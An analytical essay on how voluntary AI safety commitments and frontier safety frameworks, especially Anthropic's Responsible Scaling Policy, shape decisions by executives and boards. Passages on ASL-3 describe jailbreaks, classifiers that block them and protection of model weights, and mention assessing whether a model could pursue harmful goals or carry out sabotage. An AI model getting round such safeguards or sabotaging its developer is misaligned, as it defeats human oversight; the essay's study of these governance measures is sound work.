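# How Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Influence Executives and Boards

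## The commitments and the people they address

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that develop artificial intelligence about how they will test, secure and release their models. The promises carry no legal penalty of their own. Since 2023 most of the large developers have made several, some at the request of governments and some on their own initiative. Companies have promised, for example, to check before launch whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and to guard a model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it). The company makes these promises, but particular people have to carry them out, including the chief executive who sets launch dates, the directors who can dismiss the chief executive, and the staff who run the tests. A company can publish every document it promised without changing how these people make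 decisions.

"Non-binding" here means that a regulator cannot fine a company, a court cannot order it to comply, and no one can sue it for breach of contract merely because it dropped a voluntary commitment. Other law may still apply, for instance if the company misled investors. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported the following April that three of the four had yet to provide access. The responsible department could not fine them for this. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough in that light, a department spokesperson replied that the newest agreements "speak for themselves".

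### Pledges brokered by governments, frameworks written by companies

The Biden administration announced the first large pledge on 21 July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O’Brien's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the seven companies that made it: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Others joined later, bringing the total to 16.

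The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The last two items are broader commitments to research societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The companies intended the commitments to hold until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

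The scope is narrower than the list suggests, because commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best model the company already has. Ee and O'Brien, writing days after the announcement, quote a different threshold: "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A firm that trails the leaders might never launch a covered model under the industry-wide threshold, but under the other wording each of its new flagships would count.

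None of the eight items mentions a chief executive, a director or a board. The closest they come to addressing roles inside a company is a general promise to empower "trust and safety teams" and a rule that only people whose jobs require it may handle the model weights. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that the companies promised to red-team their models, but not to show senior people the results before a go/no-go decision, the decision whether to train, deploy or release a model. A company could therefore comply with the wording of the red-teaming promise even if the executive who approved the launch didn't see the findings until the report was published.

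The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, cover more of a company's internal workings. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 initial signatories. They include all seven of the original White House signatories, with Google listed as "Google / Google DeepMind", and nine others: Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had also signed by February 2025.

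The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and describe what the company would do on reaching one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The sixth clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to follow the earlier clauses by developing and reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so".

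That is an advance on 2023, since somebody now has to hold the job. But the clause does not specify which role, how senior, or whether directors have any part in it, and each company decides for itself what resources are sufficient. The seventh clause obliges signatories to be open about how they carry out the first six, including their internal arrangements, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information where they think disclosure would do disproportionate harm. That exception could easily cover an organisation chart with budgets.

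The job titles of the people quoted in the press release are a small clue to who handles such a promise inside a company. Cohere, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute each quoted their chief executive. OpenAI quoted its vice president of global affairs, Anthropic its head of global affairs, Meta its president of global affairs, and Amazon and Google DeepMind their general counsels. These titles are weak evidence about who approved the promise, and the policy executives and lawyers may well have had their chief executives' full backing. Still, pledges of this sort seem to enter the biggest developers through the policy and legal departments, at some distance from the people who train and release models.

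The other kind of commitment is the frontier safety framework that a company writes for itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, dates the first framework to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. A framework sets out how the developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices will follow. It usually centres on an if-then commitment that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company will have specified safeguards in place before it proceeds. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. All twelve were among the 20 Seoul signatories at that time. The count did not include the other eight, some ten months after their own deadline.

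The two kinds overlap, because the Seoul pledge is largely a promise to write a framework. Sixteen companies and two governments agreed on the pledge's wording, so no single company can rewrite it, but whoever has the authority inside a company can revise its framework. The Seoul signatories foresaw such revisions and promised to publish their reasons when their approaches changed. The framework is more immediate for an executive, since it describes approvals that he or she may have to give.

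Two more pledges followed in 2026. The White House Accord came in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for AI, on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception hosted by King Charles III. Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says none formally signed. The foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes the companies as participants who contributed to the drafting and lists no signatories, which favours the second account. The stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and it is hard to identify anyone at Nvidia or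 Microsoft whose duties changed when the principles were published.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

In an ordinary company, the chief executive runs the business and decides when a product ships, or delegates that decision. Senior management means the chief executive and the executives who report directly to that person. The board is the group of directors who appoint and oversee senior management and owe legal duties to the company. Directors are mostly part-time and depend heavily on what management chooses to bring them. A board may assign a subject to a committee of a few directors, who look into it more closely than the full board has time to.

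Safety staff rank much lower. They run the evaluations, write up the results and may recommend against a launch, but they usually can't stop one. Some companies add a challenge function, a person or group that questions risk decisions and is not responsible for the product. Formally, staff who find a dangerous test result report it to an executive, who decides what to do. The board may hear of it before the launch, after the launch or never.

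An AI company can be listed, founder-controlled and a public benefit corporation at the same time. "Listed" means that the public can buy the shares, and "founder-controlled" means that the founders hold most of the votes. "Public benefit corporation" is a legal form, available in Delaware and elsewhere, that changes what directors must weigh.

In a listed company whose shares are spread among many investors, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The board can overrule management to delay a launch for safety reasons, but if the delay costs money, investors can vote for other directors. When a founder who is also chief executive holds a majority of the votes, the directors may still have the formal power to remove the founder, but the founder can replace them. They can therefore oppose the founder only as long as the founder tolerates it.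 Public benefit status does not change who holds the votes, but it obliges directors to balance the shareholders' financial interest against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. This makes a board's decision to accept a costly delay easier to defend legally, but does not require the board to accept one.

Anthropic has been all three since its shares began trading in November 2026, and it has added a fourth element, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake, and the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That majority is four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1%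 of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Within that arrangement, each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy, have the other 49.9%, and each founder also owns more than 240 million Class A shares.

If Anthropic's safety staff objected to a launch that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted, the board could stop him but the staff could not. If the board declined, the trust could not dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It could only replace its four directors and rely on the new ones to act. Public shareholders could neither block the launch nor force one that the board had delayed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees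 together overrule the trust. If so, the trust can control the board only as far as those two groups allow.

The people in these seats are also close to one another. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, is president of the company and chairs its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that she also sits on the nominations and governance committee, which stock-exchange rules permit because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". The same article names Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee. Such rules determine who could overrule whom, but not how often anyone does.

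### Attention and its signs

Executives and directors can act on a commitment only if they notice it and keep attending to it while other business competes for their time. Attention here means the time, information and follow-up they give an issue. Outsiders cannot observe it directly, but it leaves evidence.

| Sign of attention | What one would look for | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Safety on the agenda of board and executive meetings, and how long the discussion lasts | Insiders; boards seldom publish minutes |
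| Information | Test results that reach executives or directors before a launch | Insiders, unless a framework requires such a report |
| Named responsibility | An officer or a board committee with safety as its brief | Outsiders, through filings and frameworks |
| Resources | Staff, money and computing power for safety work | Outsiders in part, where the company chooses to disclose |
| Follow-up | Someone returns to a risk after the first report and asks what happened | Insiders |
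| Decisions | A delay, a restricted release, a cancelled model | Outsiders, though seldom with the full reasons |
| Public statements | Speeches, letters, attendance at summits | Everyone |

The most visible signs of influence are among the weakest. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe, and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. A chief executive who tells new shareholders this on their first day has at least thought about it. But the promise includes no threshold or date and names no officer responsible for keeping it. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is somewhat better evidence, because two identifiable directors are now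 responsible for safety and risk, though its existence alone doesn't show how often they meet or whether they see bad news early. Stronger signs, such as who read which test report and when, mostly come to light when a company has put the duty in writing or an insider talks. Both sources are biased, since companies write down what flatters them and insiders who talk are often unhappy.

A promise can change a launch only if it gets an executive's attention, someone is responsible for acting on it, and that person has an incentive to act. Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. An executive must see the results while the launch date can still move. Someone must be responsible for responding to them, or each person will assume that a colleague is doing so. That person needs a reason to prefer an awkward delay to a smooth launch,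 or at least no reason to fear that asking for a delay will hurt their career. The order can vary. A bonus tied to safety may lead executives to pay attention when they otherwise would not, and the sixth Seoul clause starts with responsibility.

A board can also give risk more attention without changing any decision. It might set up a committee, read a longer risk report every quarter, question management sharply, and still approve each launch on the date the product team picked. This may be decoupling, organisational researchers' term for adopting a policy for outsiders while daily decisions go on as before. The directors may equally have been sincere and the models safe enough to release, and the two cases look much alike from outside. A delay is ambiguous too, since the product may not have been ready. The most informative cases are those in which someone with authority had to choose between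 keeping a promise and serving the company's commercial interest.

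## Why a promise without a penalty could change what executives do

Executives can decide whether to keep a promise only if they know that a launch would break it. One theory of how a promise without a penalty could matter therefore starts with what executives notice. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) takes up an argument made fifty years earlier by Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of organisational decisions. Simon argued that people can consider only a few of the facts and options available to them, and that the organisation they work in largely determines which ones.

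### How a promise reaches an executive's desk

Ocasio's theory rests on three principles. Decision-makers attend to a few issues at a time, and their actions depend on which issues those are. Their situation affects what they attend to more than their character does. The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which issues reach which people, and in what setting. Possible responses, which Ocasio calls "answers", also compete for attention, so an executive may see a problem clearly and never consider delaying the launch.

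The second principle draws on field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least in places that were clean except for a single piece of litter. That piece seems to have reminded them of a rule they already accepted. A safety commitment could remind executives in the same way. Hardly any executive thinks it acceptable to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, but they need to have that in mind in the week they approve the release.

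What people in a firm pay attention to depends on particular meetings, reports and administrative procedures, which Ocasio calls "procedural and communication channels". The place, length, agenda and papers of a committee meeting all affect what its members think about. Four "attention structures" govern these channels: the rules for getting ahead in the firm, the roles people hold, the resources available, and the influential individuals. These individuals can affect a meeting without attending it. For example, an absent chief executive can shape what the board's pay committee discusses.

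A commitment could create such a channel. Suppose a framework requires safety staff to test each model and send the results to a named executive, who must approve the release in writing. Staff then have to schedule the tests, someone has to report the results, and the executive has to deal with them before signing. If the framework also lists a delay or a restricted release as possible responses, the executive receives options along with the problem. The 2023 red-teaming promise creates less of a channel because it names no recipient for the results.

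Ocasio cites cognition research in which people perceived a signal faster and more accurately when they had prepared for it. By analogy, if-then commitments may also make a dangerous test result harder for managers to overlook, because they have agreed in advance what counts as one.

Ocasio also expects small differences between channels to matter. The same report might stop a launch if it arrives before marketing has announced a date, but have no effect if it arrives a week later. The theory gives no reason to think that safety will take priority, though, because companies also have channels for revenue, customers and rivals, and many of these are busier. Ocasio points out that a firm may attend to long-term threats in its strategic plan and to short-term cash in its investment decisions, so a company could be sincere about safety in its framework and still overlook it in the launch meeting.

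He presents the model as an initial formulation with very general mechanisms. That generality is a weakness, because once a decision is known, one can nearly always explain it by what the executives attended to. The theory is more useful for deciding which channels to investigate.

### The cost of going back, and a text for safety staff

A promise could also matter to an executive who already has the issue in mind. If a company has made a commitment, a journalist can compare what it said with what it did, whereas outsiders could otherwise only dispute its judgement in releasing a risky model. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford argues that backsliding can bring "public outrage and government action", and that companies take this threat to their reputation seriously.

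Wildeford concedes that the threat works only if somebody is watching. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but a company can still withdraw a promise openly, for reasons it chooses, and face little immediate consequence.

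Safety staff might cite a commitment in internal disputes. Two interview studies of people who work on AI ethics in technology companies suggest that such staff need something to cite. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. Product teams were friendly enough but put launches first, and concerns that might have delayed a launch risked going unaddressed. Ethics workers could seldom quantify their results, frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who objected took a personal risk. A written commitment would help with some of this, because it survives a reorganisation and lets an employee point to the company's promise, which is safer than saying that a colleague's product is wrong.

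Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, give a more qualified picture. Their 26 interviewees in the United States had little authority over products but made progress when they could present a change as a response to regulation or a matter of product quality. They made much less progress on other concerns. Having an argument to borrow does seem to help staff, but the arguments that worked in these companies were backed by the law or the product's success. A voluntary commitment has neither kind of backing unless executives choose to treat it as binding. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, adds that people who try to put AI principles into practice often have unclear mandates when performance measures leave out ethics. All three works concern AI ethics broadly, and staff who test for catastrophic risks may have more standing.

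### Why a promise might change nothing

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, are much less hopeful, arguing that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects them. Having these makes a firm look responsible, which brings it money, support and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve its work. For example, unenforced No Smoking signs still protect an organisation from charges of negligence, and economists' forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads them.

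When an adopted policy gets in the way of the work, an organisation could drop it, but would then lose the approval that came with it. Meyer and Rowan expect the organisation to keep the policy but decouple it from the work. Managers leave the sensitive work to professionals and do not look closely at it. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results, as hospitals did when they tried to ignore their cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders often go along with this because they too prefer to assume good faith.

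Applied to an AI developer, the theory predicts that the company will have a well-written framework and respected safety researchers, but that neither will affect when it launches products. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that people show in such arrangements as "in no way fraudulent", so a safety officer's sincerity in an interview can't rule out decoupling. They also say that an organisation without the expected structures strengthens its "internal dissidents". Publishing a framework might therefore calm safety staff down instead of giving them the influence that some hope it will.

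A gap between policy and practice doesn't reveal anyone's motive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. It found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because local managers had responded without coordinating. *Explaining institutional decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac) examined why some companies that announced share buybacks under outside pressure carried them out while others left them largely symbolic.

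In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) think that this gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more common one between means and ends. A company that promises a test and doesn't run it has the first problem. If it runs every test but the tests don't make its models any safer, the gap is between means and ends. Ali and colleagues, summarising the argument, say that the means–ends gap is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure and where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause. AI safety meets both conditions, and its outcomes are hard to measure because nobody can count the catastrophes that a test prevented. Bromley and Powell expect organisations with a means–ends gap to grow more complicated, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

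Means–ends decoupling is compatible with Ocasio's theory. An executive might read and discuss every safety report carefully, but if the reports measured the wrong thing, the added attention would not improve safety.

A company may also make a promise in order to prevent legislation. Legislators who can point to a pledge have less reason to spend effort on a bill, and the company can interpret, and often rewrite, its own rules. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, and gave the example of car makers who influence the legal standard for an adequate car. Governments may be content with this. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. That is a theoretical claim about policymakers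 in general, and applying it to the White House or Seoul pledges would require evidence of what officials privately expected.

Wildeford takes the opposite view, that this kind of voluntary commitment is a trial run for a law. Airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these practices later became the foundation of formal regulation. The two views lead to different predictions only once someone introduces a bill.

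### What each account predicts

| Account | What one would observe if it is right | What it would struggle to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Test results reach executives before launches because the framework requires it, and executives ask about them again later | Executives receive the reports and decide exactly as they did before |
| Cost of going back | Companies keep the promises that outsiders can check, let vague ones slide, and defend any change in public | Companies casually break promises that everyone can check |
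| A text for staff | Safety staff quote the commitment in disputes and sometimes win | Staff win only when they can cite a law or a product fault |
| Policy–practice decoupling | Companies publish similar frameworks but behave differently, state goals vaguely, resist inspection and work hard on their image | A company invites close inspection and acts on embarrassing results |
| Means–ends decoupling | Companies run the promised tests, add committees and keep revising their frameworks, with no measurable fall in risk | Outside checks find that the tests led to safer models |
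| Forestalling regulation | Pledges appear when laws threaten, companies cite them against bills, and interest fades with the threat | Companies support laws that would bind them to their own promises |

A published framework or a new board committee is consistent with every explanation in the table, so neither is strong evidence of influence. Support for a law is ambiguous too, because a large developer may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more. The timing of a report is stronger evidence, but only the executives' decisions can show whether the report mattered.

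### A small model of the choice

A simple model shows how these pressures might combine once an executive has noticed the choice. It is an invented illustration that comes from none of the authors above. Let G be the gain from breaking the promise, such as the revenue from launching a quarter earlier. Let p be the chance that outsiders find out, L the loss if they do, and I the internal cost, for instance resignations, which the executive bears either way. The executive keeps the promise when

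pL + I > G.

Suppose an executive would gain G = 100 by breaking a promise and lose L = 150 if exposed, with no internal cost (I = 0). If the chance of exposure, p, is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 150 = 45, which is less than 100, so the executive breaks the promise. If p is 0.8, the expected loss is 120 and the executive keeps it. The decision changes at p = 100/150, or about 0.67. An internal cost can make up for a low chance of exposure. With p still at 0.3, any I above 55 is enough for the executive to keep the promise. If L were only 80 and I were 0, the executive would break the promise even if exposure were certain.

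The wording of a commitment affects p, the chance that a breach is detected. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to test "appropriately", but if it promised to publish the results of a named test before release, outsiders can see whether it did. Outside inspection and protection for staff who speak up also raise p. At present, p may be low. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates voluntary commitments by AI developers as failing on accountability because the companies set the standards, run the evaluations and interpret the results. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but outsiders who depend on a company for information will miss some breaches.

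L depends on whether anyone would act on a discovery, such as customers who can leave, a legislature with a bill ready, or directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. I rises when an executive has to sign the decision personally, when staff would quit over it, or when pay depends on it. A company can lower G by starting safeguards long before a model needs them, so that keeping the promise takes a week instead of a quarter.

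An executive may also be able to rewrite the promise. Suppose that announcing a weaker version brings a certain loss of 40 from criticism. That is less than the average loss of 45 from secretly breaking the promise at p = 0.3, and far less than the gain of 100 given up by keeping it. At p = 0.8, an executive who would otherwise have kept the promise rewrites it instead. Better monitoring is therefore of limited use if the company can revise its framework with little loss, and a rule that slowed revisions or increased the loss from making them might do more.

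The model leaves out attention by assuming that the executive knows about the promise and sees the conflict in time. If that happens in only half of the relevant launches, the promise can affect at most half of them, even at p = 0.8. Ocasio offers his theory as an alternative to rational-choice models like this one.

Executives are also uncertain about every term. They act on their own estimate of the chance of exposure, so an executive who puts it at 0.3 when it is really 0.8 will break the promise and usually get caught. Test results may not show clearly whether the company has broken its promise, and an executive under pressure has an obvious reason to conclude that it hasn't.

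Rivals change the calculation most. Wildeford describes competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful but each does better by cutting corners. In the model, suppose G is 100 if the rival waits and 160 if the rival launches, because a company that delays then loses customers as well as time. With an expected loss of 45, the executive breaks the promise whatever the rival does, but with an expected loss of 120, the executive keeps it only if the rival waits. Two companies facing the larger loss could end up both waiting or both racing, and each would need some assurance that the other will wait.

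*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) studies a race to develop AI using evolutionary game theory, which models how more successful strategies spread through a population. In the model, developers choose whether to commit to acting safely, and either their peers or an institution punishes those who commit and then break their word. With that punishment in place, commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario considered for a short race. AI companies can break the pledges and frameworks they have made since 2023 without penalty unless customers, staff, directors or governments impose one.

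## Capability thresholds that make safety a condition of launch

An if-then commitment can create a penalty without outside enforcement, because a team that neglects the promised safeguards delays a product that executives want to sell.

### From a threshold to a launch decision

Anthropic (2026), in a review of its own policy, gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon. The company writes that ability down as a threshold before any model has it. When a new model is nearly ready, staff test for the ability, and someone decides whether the results mean the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the policy calls for stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Whoever makes the final go/no-go decision has to check that the safeguards are in place and delay the launch if they aren't.

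Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. ASL-2 was in force in 2024. The stricter ASL-3 has a deployment standard, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it better understood what such models could do.

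A general principle, such as a promise to release models responsibly, gives nobody a specific task. An executive can sincerely agree with it without ever having to apply it to a particular model. An if-then commitment requires someone to check before each launch whether the safeguards are ready. If they aren't, the product team has a reason to take the problem to its superiors. In Ocasio's terms, safety enters a channel that executives already watch.

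Two insider accounts describe how this theory worked in practice at Anthropic. One is the company's own review, published on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, and it concluded that this part had largely worked. The other is a longer personal account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this one. He therefore had reasons to show that the original idea worked and that the version he replaced did not, so his account is most convincing where it supports neither claim.

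### What the ASL-3 standard got done

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. In October 2024, Anthropic described on its policy page how it planned to defend against jailbreaks under ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). It would control who had access, run classifiers (separate models that check each request and answer and block dangerous ones), monitor conversations afterwards, and respond quickly to any jailbreak it found. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025. According to the review, the policy led the company to build more accurate classifiers, and the company could meet the whole standard at a reasonable cost.

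Karnofsky calls this a partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very similar to the policy, and that researchers prioritized its main classifier project largely because of it. But he thinks much of the effect came from coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, or decided who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that offered Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. The staff involved reported to different managers, had other urgent work, and did not all agree on what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, some would have made jailbreaks a priority and others would not, leaving the defences weak. The Responsible Scaling Officer,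 who oversees compliance with the policy, met regularly with the departments to keep their work coordinated.

Most of Karnofsky's account describes staff in the middle of the company. Senior management appears mainly as the people who supported the goal and would be annoyed if staff missed it. Directors appear when Anthropic wanted to explain to them and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on the resulting report and found that writing it showed staff where their defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

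The chief executive also appears to know what the filters cost. In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic with a list of costly safety choices. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the list included very aggressive biological filtering. He accepts that the choices were expensive, but suspects that Anthropic was forced into several of them for other reasons.

Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, because it sells a model with extensive knowledge of biology and a scandal could lose it customers and lead to new laws. The review notes that some other companies have deployed similar classifiers, but it also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks within months. Neither insider account compares Anthropic with a similar developer that had no framework, so the claim that the policy made the difference rests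 on the judgement of people who worked there. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth all the effort.

The mechanism may also be weaker elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's assessment of AI developers, describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds or do not make clear who has authority to decide, which makes a bad result easier to dispute or ignore.

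### Security work and its side effects

Karnofsky is more ambivalent about information security. The ASL-3 security standard prompted an effort across Anthropic that concentrated on a handful of measures. The most prominent was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy a file as large as a model's weights. He thinks Anthropic was right to hire and build up its security teams, but he is less sure that protecting the weights was the best priority. He worries that the company neglected the many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

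If Karnofsky is right, the policy misdirected some of the engineers' effort, but that is also fairly good evidence that it influenced their work. Under policy–practice decoupling, their work would not have changed. Karnofsky instead describes engineers putting real effort into particular controls because the standard seemed to call for them, which is closer to Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends.

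Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to be able to stop even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others thought such insiders were outside the standard's scope, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the limit on outgoing data. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled the matter by amending a footnote that had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The company called the revision minor, and Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. Even so, the revision relaxed a launch requirement that was about to apply. In the earlier model of an executive's choice, this is the option of rewriting the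 promise, and it seems to have done the company little harm.

Staff can also focus on a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose, and Karnofsky warns that people will do this when a rule seems unreasonable to them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several places where it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and explained that the extra days had produced better tests. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, and without these a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic judged the risk from all the lapses to be minimal. Going by its own account, no outsider had checked that judgement when it made the list.

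### Thresholds that are too costly to reach

The process also depends on tests that can show when a model has crossed a threshold, and in biology they often could not. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the danger they guarded against was real.

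In that case, Anthropic was unsure whether it needed the safeguards and applied them as a precaution. This was feasible, but the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps resisting their jailbreaks too. The review cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable states' top-priority operations is not currently possible. Anthropic's leaders meanwhile saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

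He describes two effects on staff. First, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Second, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would now have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. In its official review, Anthropic is more reserved and attributes the difficulty to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

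The cost of a safeguard can affect how a company interprets a test. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the company would lose 200 if the model had crossed it and the company had not declared this. The expected loss from not declaring is 0.4 × 200 = 80. If declaring costs 20 because the safeguards are nearly ready, the company declares. If declaring costs 150 because it means a long pause, the company does not, although the evidence is the same. A 10% chance would be enough to justify declaring in the first case, while the second would require 75%. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who face a high cost may ask for stronger evidence.

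The case of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard this is to detect from outside. One threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in writing that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and its obligation.

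The sequence looks convenient for Anthropic, but Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before this model existed. Although the company did not declare the threshold reached, it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and so did some of the work that a declaration would have required. Outsiders still can't tell whether the model was below the threshold or whether Anthropic's staff needed unusually strong evidence to say otherwise.

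### Deadlines in place of conditions

Anthropic responded to these problems with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops the earlier pledge to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections and still promises at least ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The stricter security levels now appear only among the industry recommendations. Anthropic puts its notes on ASLs in an appendix to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

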